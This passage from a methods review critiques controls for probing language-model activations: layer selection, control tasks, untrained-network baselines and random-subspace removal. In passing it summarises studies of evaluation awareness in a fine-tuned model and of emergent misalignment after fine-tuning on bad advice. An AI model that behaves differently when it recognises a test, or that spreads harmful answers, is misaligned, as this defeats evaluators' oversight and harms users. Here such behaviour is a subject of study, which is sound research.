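The differences range from 0.03 to 0.07, and one shuffled score per combination isn't enough to calculate a p-value. The comparison is also approximate. Mishra and colleagues compare the shuffled scores with real scores of 0.71 to 0.77, but the real scores for clinical notes on held-out questions average only 0.631. The shuffled scores may therefore come from an earlier evaluation they describe, which also tested rewritten versions of the training questions.

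Mishra and colleagues checked how the choice of layer affected their main finding, that probes lose little accuracy when the style changes. The average drop from the textbook style was 0.095 with the best layer for each style, and 0.160 with a single layer chosen on textbook questions alone. Some of this difference could be real, since different layers may suit different styles. But someone who deploys a probe may have to choose one layer without knowing how users will write, so the larger drop is the relevant one for them.

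Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, disclose that they chose the best layer using the same scores they report. They tested whether probes on diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly updating a partly masked sequence, could distinguish programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. They trained the probes on activations averaged over the response and evaluated them with five-fold cross-validation grouped by problem. For the model DiffuCoder-7B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.842 on 95 attempts at 19 problems.

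Luck in choosing the layer can't plausibly explain a score this high. If two of the five attempts at each problem passed, the average AUROC of a probe with no signal would have a standard error of about 0.066 over the 19 problems, or 0.081 if only one passed. The real score is more than four of these standard errors above chance, while the best of 30 independent layers with no signal would be only about two above chance on average.

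Selection matters much more for the comparison with the model's own confidence. A simple measure based on DiffuCoder's confidence in each token had an AUROC of 0.838, 0.004 below the probe's. This small lead could easily come from the search, because the probe's score was the best of many layers and the confidence measure involved no choice of layer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model, confidence scored higher than the probe, 0.703 to 0.677, even though the probe's layer was selected. Miglani and colleagues conclude that the probes offer no consistent benefit over confidence, and correcting for the choice of layer could only strengthen that conclusion.

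They also ran 200 shuffles, moving labels only between attempts at the same problem. In the comparison with confidence, they chose the best layer again after each shuffle, which amounts to taking the maximum over layers. But they reused the original probe scores instead of refitting the probes, and the shortcut for fixed probes doesn't apply because they used cross-validation. In their final-layer analyses, they picked the peak before shuffling, so those null scores don't account for that choice. They acknowledge both problems, don't claim statistical significance, and say a proper test would refit the probes for each shuffle and evaluate the layer choice separately.

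*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* raises the same question about positions. The researchers tried each of ten probes at 11 positions in a model they had fine-tuned to emit a marker when it recognised a test. For each probe and position, they picked the layer that worked best on held-out examples from the original model, before fine-tuning, and kept it fixed, so the marker labels did not influence the choice of layer.

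They were less strict in choosing the position. They name the point just before the model's reasoning as the strongest, based on the same test scores that they report, and describe no separate data for this choice. The median AUROC there is 0.661, for one of 110 combinations of probe and position. Two other combinations score higher, with 0.687 at the first token of the user's message and 0.662 over its last ten tokens. They give a reason to distrust the first token on one benchmark, where the opening word of the prompt almost determines whether the marker appears. The score over the last ten tokens is effectively tied with the score just before the reasoning.

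The median also hides how much the scores vary across benchmarks. At the chosen position, the best probe had AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.794 on two benchmarks, and 0.527 and 0.512 on the other two. The median of 0.661 is halfway between 0.527 and 0.794, so it isn't close to any of the four scores.

To estimate what chance alone would produce, the researchers chose layers for 12 neutral directions in the same way as for the probes. At the position they call strongest, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. Across all 110 combinations of ten probes and 11 positions, eight exceed the 95th percentile for their position. A 5 percent false positive rate would produce five or six by chance, and five of the eight occur together at the end of the reasoning, where similar probes are likely to succeed or fail together. The 95th percentile is a rough estimate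 because it comes from only 12 directions, and it accounts for the choice of layer but not for the search over probes and positions.

The study's overall conclusion that none of its methods detects the marker reliably still holds, because picking the best position can only have made the probes look better. Its claim about which position is strongest is less secure. The study already used held-out examples from the original model to choose the layer at each position, and it could have used them to choose the position too.

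## Control tasks and untrained networks

A permutation test can show that activations predict a label better than chance, but not what information in the activations the prediction relies on. If the label is "noun" or "verb", the probe may just be recognising each word. Two baselines address this. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) also fits probes to a network with random weights, to measure how much of the score depends on training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the trained network and gives each word a random label, to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words.

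### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. They built the control task as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word, such as "dog", however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, using the frequencies of the real tags.
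3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag of its type, in training and test sentences alike.
4. Train a probe of the same design on these tags and score it on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
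| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes with a hidden layer are small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons. The larger one beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its greater ability to memorize could easily explain its advantage on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective, but dropout did not. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

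Even the linear probe gets 71.2 percent of the random tags right. It has a separate w for each of the 45 tags, which gives it about 46,000 parameters. It also doesn't have to memorise the whole vocabulary to reach this accuracy, because a few common words make up much of any text.

### Recognising a word in a new sentence

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives "dog" the same random tag in every sentence, so a probe that recognises the word can tag it correctly in sentences it has never seen. The highest achievable score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. If they had instead shuffled the tags occurrence by occurrence, "dog" might have been a verb in one sentence and an adverb in the next, and even the most powerful probe could only have guessed the tags in new sentences. A probe can therefore score well on the control task's held-out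 sentences by memorising each word's tag, though memorising individual training examples would not help.

Real probes do benefit from recognizing words they saw in training. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained probes to tell whether one word names a broader category of another, as "animal" does for "dog". Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the category word was new, and below 0.60 when both words were new. In their own study, Cao and colleagues let no word appear in both the training and test data, even in another form such as a plural. Word recognition then can't help the probe on the test data, but this split requires discarding every pair that has one word in the training set and the other in the test set.

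Some recent studies use "control task" to mean something else. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), every question gets its own random answer from A to D. A probe can't predict these answers for held-out questions, so its control accuracy there should be about 25 percent however much it can memorise. Selectivity is then little more than accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control that swaps whole sequences of labels between texts. Accuracy on this control stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy possible from guessing by position alone. Both are reasonable shuffled-label checks, but neither measures how well a probe could score by recognising something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is closer to the original control task because it gives each position, rather than each word, a fixed random label.

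In the imaginary study, the researcher could give each distinct word at position 12 a random label and use that label for every text with that word there. This only works if the words recur. If nearly all 300 texts have a different word at position 12, the control probe will score at chance however well it can memorize labels.

### The dispute over powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang concluded that a good probe should be selective. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can find. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activation R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

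I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can measure H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and Pimentel and colleagues' probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the information was at least 3.38 bits. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits for the same activations.

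Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that learns nothing about language. They also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, since people learn words that way.

Their alternative keeps the real labels and replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word. In English, a probe on these word vectors had a loss of 0.39 bits, so BERT's activations added 0.16 bits of information, or 4.4 percent of the total uncertainty. BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but these probes still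 missed some of the information in the activations.

A perfect probe would cause a different problem, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. If every sentence produces different activations, an unlimited probe can work out the sentence from them and then compute any label the sentence determines. Its score would depend on the language, not the network. On a map of scores by layer and position, nearly every cell after the words that determine the label would be equally bright. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a measure of how easily a probe can extract information. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum of the activations is a crude way to measure this.

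Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe learns. They also found that choosing probes by control tasks and choosing them by Pimentel and colleagues' word-vector baseline have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and lead to very similar choices in practice. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts that accuracy alone is uninformative about the activations and proposes weighing accuracy against the probe's complexity.

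### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of how easily a probe can extract labels from activations that doesn't require choosing a probe size. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first portion uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that portion, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. Encoding a label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

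The description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels, and it is small when a probe can learn them from few examples. With 200 yes-or-no labels, the first 20 take one bit each. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 180 take 0.15 bits each, for a total of 47 bits. Random labels take at least 200 bits on average, and more if the probe is overconfident, because a correct label to which it gave a probability of only 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

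Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

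They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For parts of speech, first-layer accuracy was 97.8 percent with the trained weights and 95.7 percent with random ones, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The difference was less clear for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There, the description length was 55 kilobits for the trained second layer and 65 for the random one, but a second way of computing it gave 56.8 and 54.3, which favours the random network.

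Researchers still use the method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both ways of computing it. The method is difficult to apply to per-position probes because they have few texts to train on. Voita and Titov's first portion was 0.1 percent of the data, which would be less than one text in a cell with 200.

### What selectivity measures

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and untrained networks lead to opposite conclusions. They trained a series of vectors to place before the text so that the language model GPT-2 would output the part of speech itself, without a separate classifier. They compared this method with conventional probes, both on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

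| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the least selective of the three methods on trained GPT-2. But on the untrained copy it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which gets 6.58 percent, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues attributed this contradiction to a false assumption behind control tasks, that the score on random tags depends only on the probe. The score fell from 74.48 to 7.66 when the untrained network replaced the trained one, so the control task measures how easily a particular method can recognise words in particular activations.

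Prompting learned three quarters of the random tags on the trained model, so Li and colleagues' result doesn't show that it is unable to memorise. They suggest that noise in a random network may keep the added vectors, which work through GPT-2's own layers, from being trained properly.

Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence on the activations to compare two layers of ELMo. A linear probe predicted the real tags slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but the gap was larger for random tags (71.2 versus 65.2 percent). They attribute this to words being easier to recognise in the first layer, which may account for its small lead on the real tags.

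Selectivity can be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks it through the training of two Pythia models, and it was below zero at every stage for two properties of a sentence's grammatical structure. The control labels depend only on the word, whereas these properties also depend on the rest of the sentence, so selectivity subtracts the score on an easier task from the score on a harder one. A negative result therefore doesn't mean the activations lack the information. The control scores also hardly changed during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve was almost the same as the real score curve shifted up or down.

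### Why random weights pass on words and their order

An untrained network's activations still depend on the text, because each token in its vocabulary is assigned a random vector. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are nearly perpendicular, and their cosine similarity is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. If the probe's weight vector w is the vector for "awful", its score is high where that word occurs and close to zero elsewhere. The layers of a transformer add to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so a probe can usually still detect the word in later layers.

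Attention carries information about each word to other positions. With small random weights, attention draws about equally on all available tokens, so each position receives a scrambled average of their vectors. In an average of 20 random vectors, each contributes a twentieth, but that is still about 14 times the average's typical overlap with the vector of a word that isn't among them. A linear probe can therefore detect which words occurred.

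Untrained networks also preserve information about word order. BERT and GPT-2 add a different vector at each position, and in untrained copies these vectors are random but still differ. The LSTM, an older type of network used in ELMo and in Zhang and Bowman's models, reads one word at a time and transforms its memory at each step, so a word from five steps ago affects the memory differently than the previous word does.

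Probes can score well on many tasks using only the words and their order. Zhang and Bowman's best trained models beat the untrained LSTM by only a few percentage points when the probes had all the labelled data, and by more when they had fewer training examples. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on its outputs got 96.3 percent of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.6 percent for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained LSTM and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words.

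According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. However, an untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, which shows that the encoding need not come from the layers under study. The trained word vectors supplied much of the encoding in that LSTM.

### A test against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised) bases a formal test on untrained networks. Its opening example parallels the brain-scan study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. The researchers fed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some directions in some layers correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe scored above chance in cross-validation.

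The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after such a correction. The probe's score, however, may reflect real information that doesn't come from training, because a randomly initialized BERT preserves information about its input words, and words such as "awful" predict a bad review.

Their test works like a permutation test but randomises the network's weights instead of the labels. They fit the same probe to 100 randomised networks, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

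| Property | Model and data | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 review sentences | Large effects in all trained layers | No layer significantly better |
| Word class | BERT, 500 sentences | Larger effects | Smaller effects, significant only in middle layers |
| Place coordinates | Pythia-160m, place names | Z ≈ 100 for the token vectors | Z ≈ 25 in the final layers |

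Z is the distance between two results in standard deviations, so it also depends on how much the baseline varies. For the place coordinates, the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent, and the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. The Z of 25 therefore indicates a consistent but small improvement.

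Fitting a probe to a network with entirely random weights shows what the probe can get from the text without any training of the network. Comparing the trained network with one that keeps its trained token vectors but has random weights elsewhere shows what the trained layers add to those vectors. Neither comparison can show that a layer lacks the information, and the researchers caution against reading the word-class result that way.

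The sentiment result doesn't prove that trained and random BERT are equally good either. With ten-fold cross-validation, each probe was trained on only 900 sentences, each represented by 768 activation values. A probe can fit any labels on that few sentences, and the resulting noise could hide a real difference. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, though it never became statistically significant.

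A significant result can still have other explanations, because training improves a network's representation of many things, including the topic, style and difficulty of a text, and any of these may predict the label. In Jalal-Kamali's study, a comparison with a smaller trained model showed that the ambiguity of the requests predicted the label. A comparison with an untrained network would probably not have shown this, because an untrained network represents ambiguity less well than a trained one. The test also can't establish that the model uses the information.

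Another baseline that the paper recommends, randomly rotating the activations, takes almost no compute but doesn't work for linear probes. Rotating w in the same way produces exactly the same scores, so the real and rotated results would always tie. An L2 penalty doesn't prevent this, because rotation doesn't change the length of w.

Researchers sometimes use random vectors instead of an untrained network. Cao and colleagues drew a new vector for each word occurrence and subtracted the resulting probe score, which removes only what a probe can achieve by learning how common each label is. The vectors contain no information about the text, so this baseline is much easier to beat than an untrained network. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses random vectors alongside three other baselines: shuffled labels, the same network before its first training step, and a probe given only the count of each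 token in the prompt. The token-count baseline directly tests whether the words alone are enough to predict the label.

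## Removing a probe's directions and removing random ones of the same rank

The controls described so far test whether a probe has found real information, but a model may hold information that it never uses. To test whether the model uses what the probe found, researchers remove the probe's directions from the activations while the model runs and measure how much its performance drops. Removing any part of an activation can lower performance, so they repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions.

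### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this comparison to find out whether BERT relies on grammatical properties when it predicts words. They removed each property with an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear classifier for the property to the activations.
2. Remove the classifier's directions, one per class, from every activation.
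3. Fit a new classifier to what remains and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.

BERT then predicts words from what is left of the activations. If removing the learned directions harms these predictions more than removing random ones, Elazar and colleagues conclude that the learned directions matter for the task. Otherwise, they conclude that there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

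The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. It starts high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Before removal | Random directions removed | Learned directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
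| Named entity | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Removing the directions learned for the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, so most of the loss comes from what the learned directions contain. The result for dependencies is much less informative, because removing 96 percent of the dimensions makes BERT fail whether the directions are learned or random.

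A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance fell when the property was removed.

The learned directions may also encode properties correlated with the one under study. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back to the model as an extra input and trained the output layer to use it. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.78 percent for dependencies, so INLP must have removed other information too.

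### Constructing the two projections

To remove several directions at once, a researcher first orthonormalises them, which means replacing them with perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. These form the columns of a matrix U with d rows and k columns, where d is the length of an activation and k is the rank. The altered activation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Uᵀh contains k numbers, each giving how far h extends along one of the directions. Multiplying by U turns these numbers back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from h. For example, if h = (2, 1) and U has the single column (0.6, 0.8), then Uᵀh = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the removed direction.

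The control uses the same formula with a random U:

1. Fill a matrix of d rows and k columns with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.
2. Orthonormalise its columns, for example with a QR decomposition.
3. Apply the projection at the same layer and positions, and on the same texts, as the learned one.

Drawing the entries of the random vectors from a standard normal distribution makes every k-dimensional subspace equally likely. Elazar and colleagues used a uniform distribution instead, which makes little difference in 768 dimensions if its range is centred on zero. If all the entries were positive, every random vector would point partly in the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

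With per-position probes, the researcher has to match the rank of the random control separately at each position, because INLP might need to remove five directions at one position and 60 at the next. Even at equal rank, removing random directions does different amounts of damage at different positions. The last token's activation leads directly to the model's next word, while earlier activations can affect that word only through attention.

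The necessary rank can also vary between copies of the same model. *Refit the Probe* applied INLP to four small networks that differed only in their random seed. INLP had to remove 72 directions on average, with a standard deviation of 35, but only 23 from one of the networks. A control that removed 72 random directions from that network would remove too many.

### When the number of directions is not the rank

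Some learned directions can be weighted sums of others, which makes their rank lower than their number. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments and compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of all other activations. LEACE also works in a single step and has been proven to remove all linear information about the property.

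| BERT's accuracy (%) after removing | Dependency | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP directions | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| As many random directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean-projection directions | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| As many random directions | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE directions | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| As many random directions | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

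Removing random directions did more damage than removing INLP's directions in two of the three cases. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the learned directions always did more damage than removing random ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP removes too much besides the property and recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler and faster.

INLP probably failed partly because its random control removed too much. For dependencies, INLP used 779 directions, which can't all be linearly independent because the activations have only 768 dimensions. But 779 random vectors almost certainly span the whole space, so removing them leaves nothing. For the 45 parts of speech, removing 765 random directions leaves only three dimensions.

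Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' measurements on BERT with masked words support this explanation. INLP used 738 directions for dependencies but reduced the rank of the activations by only 425. Afterward, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the originals, compared with 0.19 for the random control. Removing 738 independent random directions should leave a similarity of about √(30/768), or 0.20, so the control removed almost everything.

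For the 45 parts of speech, the two studies reached opposite conclusions because their random controls differed. INLP's result was similar in both, at 12.31 percent in the original and 14.60 percent in the repetition, but the random control fell from 56.47 percent with 585 directions to 4.86 percent with 765. To match the rank, a researcher can orthonormalise the learned directions, drop any that are linear combinations of the others, and draw as many random directions as remain.

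### What rank matching misses

Two subspaces of the same rank can contain very different shares of an activation's squared length. For an activation h with d dimensions, the squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates along any d perpendicular directions. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so it contains 1/d of the squared length on average, and a random subspace of rank k contains k/d. When d is 4,096, a random subspace of rank 10 contains an average of 0.24 percent.

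The same average applies to the variance of the activations across texts. For any U, the share is

share of variance = trace(UᵀCU) / trace(C),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The k directions a probe learns usually account for more than k/d of the variance in d-dimensional activations, which is the average share for k random directions. Training favors directions along which the classes lie far apart, and the distance between classes adds to the variance. An L2 penalty strengthens this tendency, because a probe with small weights can separate the classes only along directions in which the activations vary a lot.

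Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, compared how much of the variance in activations a probe's direction and random directions account for. Zhao scored 636 short sentences from −5 for despair to 5 for compassion and peace, and fitted probes to predict this score from the activations of five models. The learned direction accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Random directions accounted for 0.049 to 0.259 percent on average, and none of the 500 that Zhao drew for each model accounted for as much as the learned one.

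The random directions' shares of the variance are close to what the formula predicts. MiniLM, the smallest model, has activations with 384 dimensions, so the formula gives 1/384, or 0.26 percent. Qwen2.5-3B has activations with 2,048 dimensions, so the formula gives 1/2,048, or 0.049 percent. The learned direction held about six times as much variance as a random one in MiniLM and about 100 times as much in Qwen2.5-3B.

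Mean projection also removes more of the activations than its random control does. For dependencies in masked BERT, removing its 41 directions left vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the originals, so those directions held roughly a third of the squared length. The 41 random directions held about 5 percent. Mean projection's clear lead over its control may therefore come partly from how much it removes.

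Nadaf (2026) acknowledges this limitation in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf then derived a low-rank "persona" subspace from the differences between the activations under the two prompts.

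After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same rank resulted in a rate of 27.5 percent.

Nadaf notes that the control matches the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the residual stream removed. Each activation vector has 5,120 dimensions, so even a random subspace of rank 8 would hold about 0.16 percent of its squared length. The control shows that the removal procedure doesn't prevent misalignment by itself, but it doesn't rule out that removing any equally large part of the activations would have prevented it.

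In the same experiment, the average coherence of the answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, which is evidence against general damage to the model. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the removal may have prevented more than the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

### Stricter controls

Fitting directions to shuffled labels gives a more comparable control. These directions are combinations of real activations, so they tend to follow the directions in which the activations vary. In Zhao's study, they accounted for more variance than random directions but less than the learned direction.

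Zhao separately removed the learned direction and a shuffled-label direction, each time fitting a new probe to what remained and measuring R², the share of the variation in the scores that the probe explains. For Qwen2.5-3B, R² was 0.781 before any removal, 0.776 after removing the shuffled-label direction and 0.273 after removing the learned direction. Much of the information therefore lies along the learned direction, but Zhao tested new probes and not the model's output, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

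Principal components are a harder control, since no other subspace of the same rank holds more variance. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the shortest path between two points in a tree. They trained probes to predict the distance between points and each point's depth, then removed the probes' six directions. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing the first six principal components of the activations, computed over the model's whole reasoning. Removing the first six components computed from only the tokens that name points in the tree lowered accuracy slightly more.

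If removing a probe's directions has the same effect as removing principal components, that doesn't show that the model ignores the property, because the components may contain it. Some overlap was inevitable for Dawes and colleagues because they fitted their probes within the first ten principal components of the tokens that name points, and any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions.

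Fitting the probes this way also makes an ordinary random subspace a very weak control. The ten components hold about 90 percent of the variance in most layers, while six random directions out of 5,120 hold about 0.1 percent. This weakens Dawes and colleagues' comparison on mathematics problems. Removing the distance probe's directions lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points and a chat model's by 33.77, while removing random directions of the same rank lowered them by 2.75 and 6.23 points, respectively. They tested only problems that the models had solved before the removal, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy. The random control at least measures that effect.

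A researcher can also match the share of variance directly. On average, a random subspace of rank k within the first m principal components holds k/m of those components' variance. Suppose ten learned directions hold 5 percent of the total variance and the first 100 components hold 50 percent. Ten random directions within those 100 components also hold 5 percent on average. They overlap with the learned directions more than random directions from the full activation space would, so removing them may also remove some of the property, which makes the control conservative.

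To match a single probe direction, *Refit the Probe* draws 10,000 random directions and keeps the 200 whose variance is closest to that of the probe's direction, ideally within 20 percent. Removing these never reduced the model's accuracy above chance by more than 0.4 percent. However, the procedure allows a wider range when fewer than 200 directions are within 20 percent. The probe's direction often had tens of times the variance of a random one, so 10,000 draws may include few close matches.

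### Removing too little or too much

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where it was known which properties should matter. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single noun phrase. By design, the answer depends only on how the two phrases relate in meaning and on whether the context allows a broader or a narrower term.

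One of the models, a version of RoBERTa, had an accuracy of 79.8 percent. Removing the two properties together raised this by 0.3 points. When Rozanova and colleagues then used INLP to remove the correct answer itself, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In a similar model, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little, since properties with two or three classes take up few directions and the activations hold much of the information about them in several places. They consider it unlikely that the models used some other cue in the sentences instead. Removing the same number of random directions also had no effect. So if removing the learned directions and removing random ones both have no effect, a researcher can't conclude that the model doesn't use the property. This also weakens Elazar and colleagues' conclusion about phrase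 boundaries, which have only two classes.

*Refit the Probe* recommends fitting a new probe after the removal to check whether the property is gone. In one example, a small transformer was trained on Dyck, a task that involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested. A probe read the nesting depth with perfect accuracy, and after its direction was removed, a new probe did too. The model's own accuracy fell considerably, but this can't show that the model needs the nesting depth, because the depth was still readable.

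Removing a probe's direction can leave the label readable when an activation contains the same information twice. Suppose the activation is h = (y, y), where y is the label, and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the label. The removal makes the model fail if it relied on the first number but has no effect if it relied on the second.

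INLP removes directions until new probes fail, but this can take so many directions that removing the same number of random ones also damages the model. *Refit the Probe* tested this on two pretrained models with 768-dimensional activations, fine-tuned either on Dyck or on Parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd. A loss of 1 in the table means the model fell to chance.

| Task | Model | Average number of directions removed | Loss, learned directions | Loss, random directions |
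|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Dyck | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Dyck | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

On Parity, removing the learned directions reduced performance far more than removing random ones. On Dyck, removing a random third of Pythia's dimensions reduced its performance by 0.418, so the drop of 0.918 from removing the learned directions is much weaker evidence. Removing about as many random directions from Mamba reduced its performance on Parity by only 0.013, which shows that a control from one task or model can't be used for another.

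Removing even 256 directions often failed to remove the property completely. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models, so the measured losses from removing learned directions may be smaller than those from complete removal. The measured losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.352 for Pythia on Parity.

Comparing the losses at a smaller rank can make the result clearer. In the small transformer trained on Dyck, whose activations have 128 dimensions, removing 100 learned directions gave a loss of 0.932, and removing 100 random ones gave 0.586. With 32 directions, the losses were 0.829 for learned and 0.038 for random. Plotting both losses against the number of directions removed shows when removing random directions also becomes damaging.

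### How many random subspaces to draw

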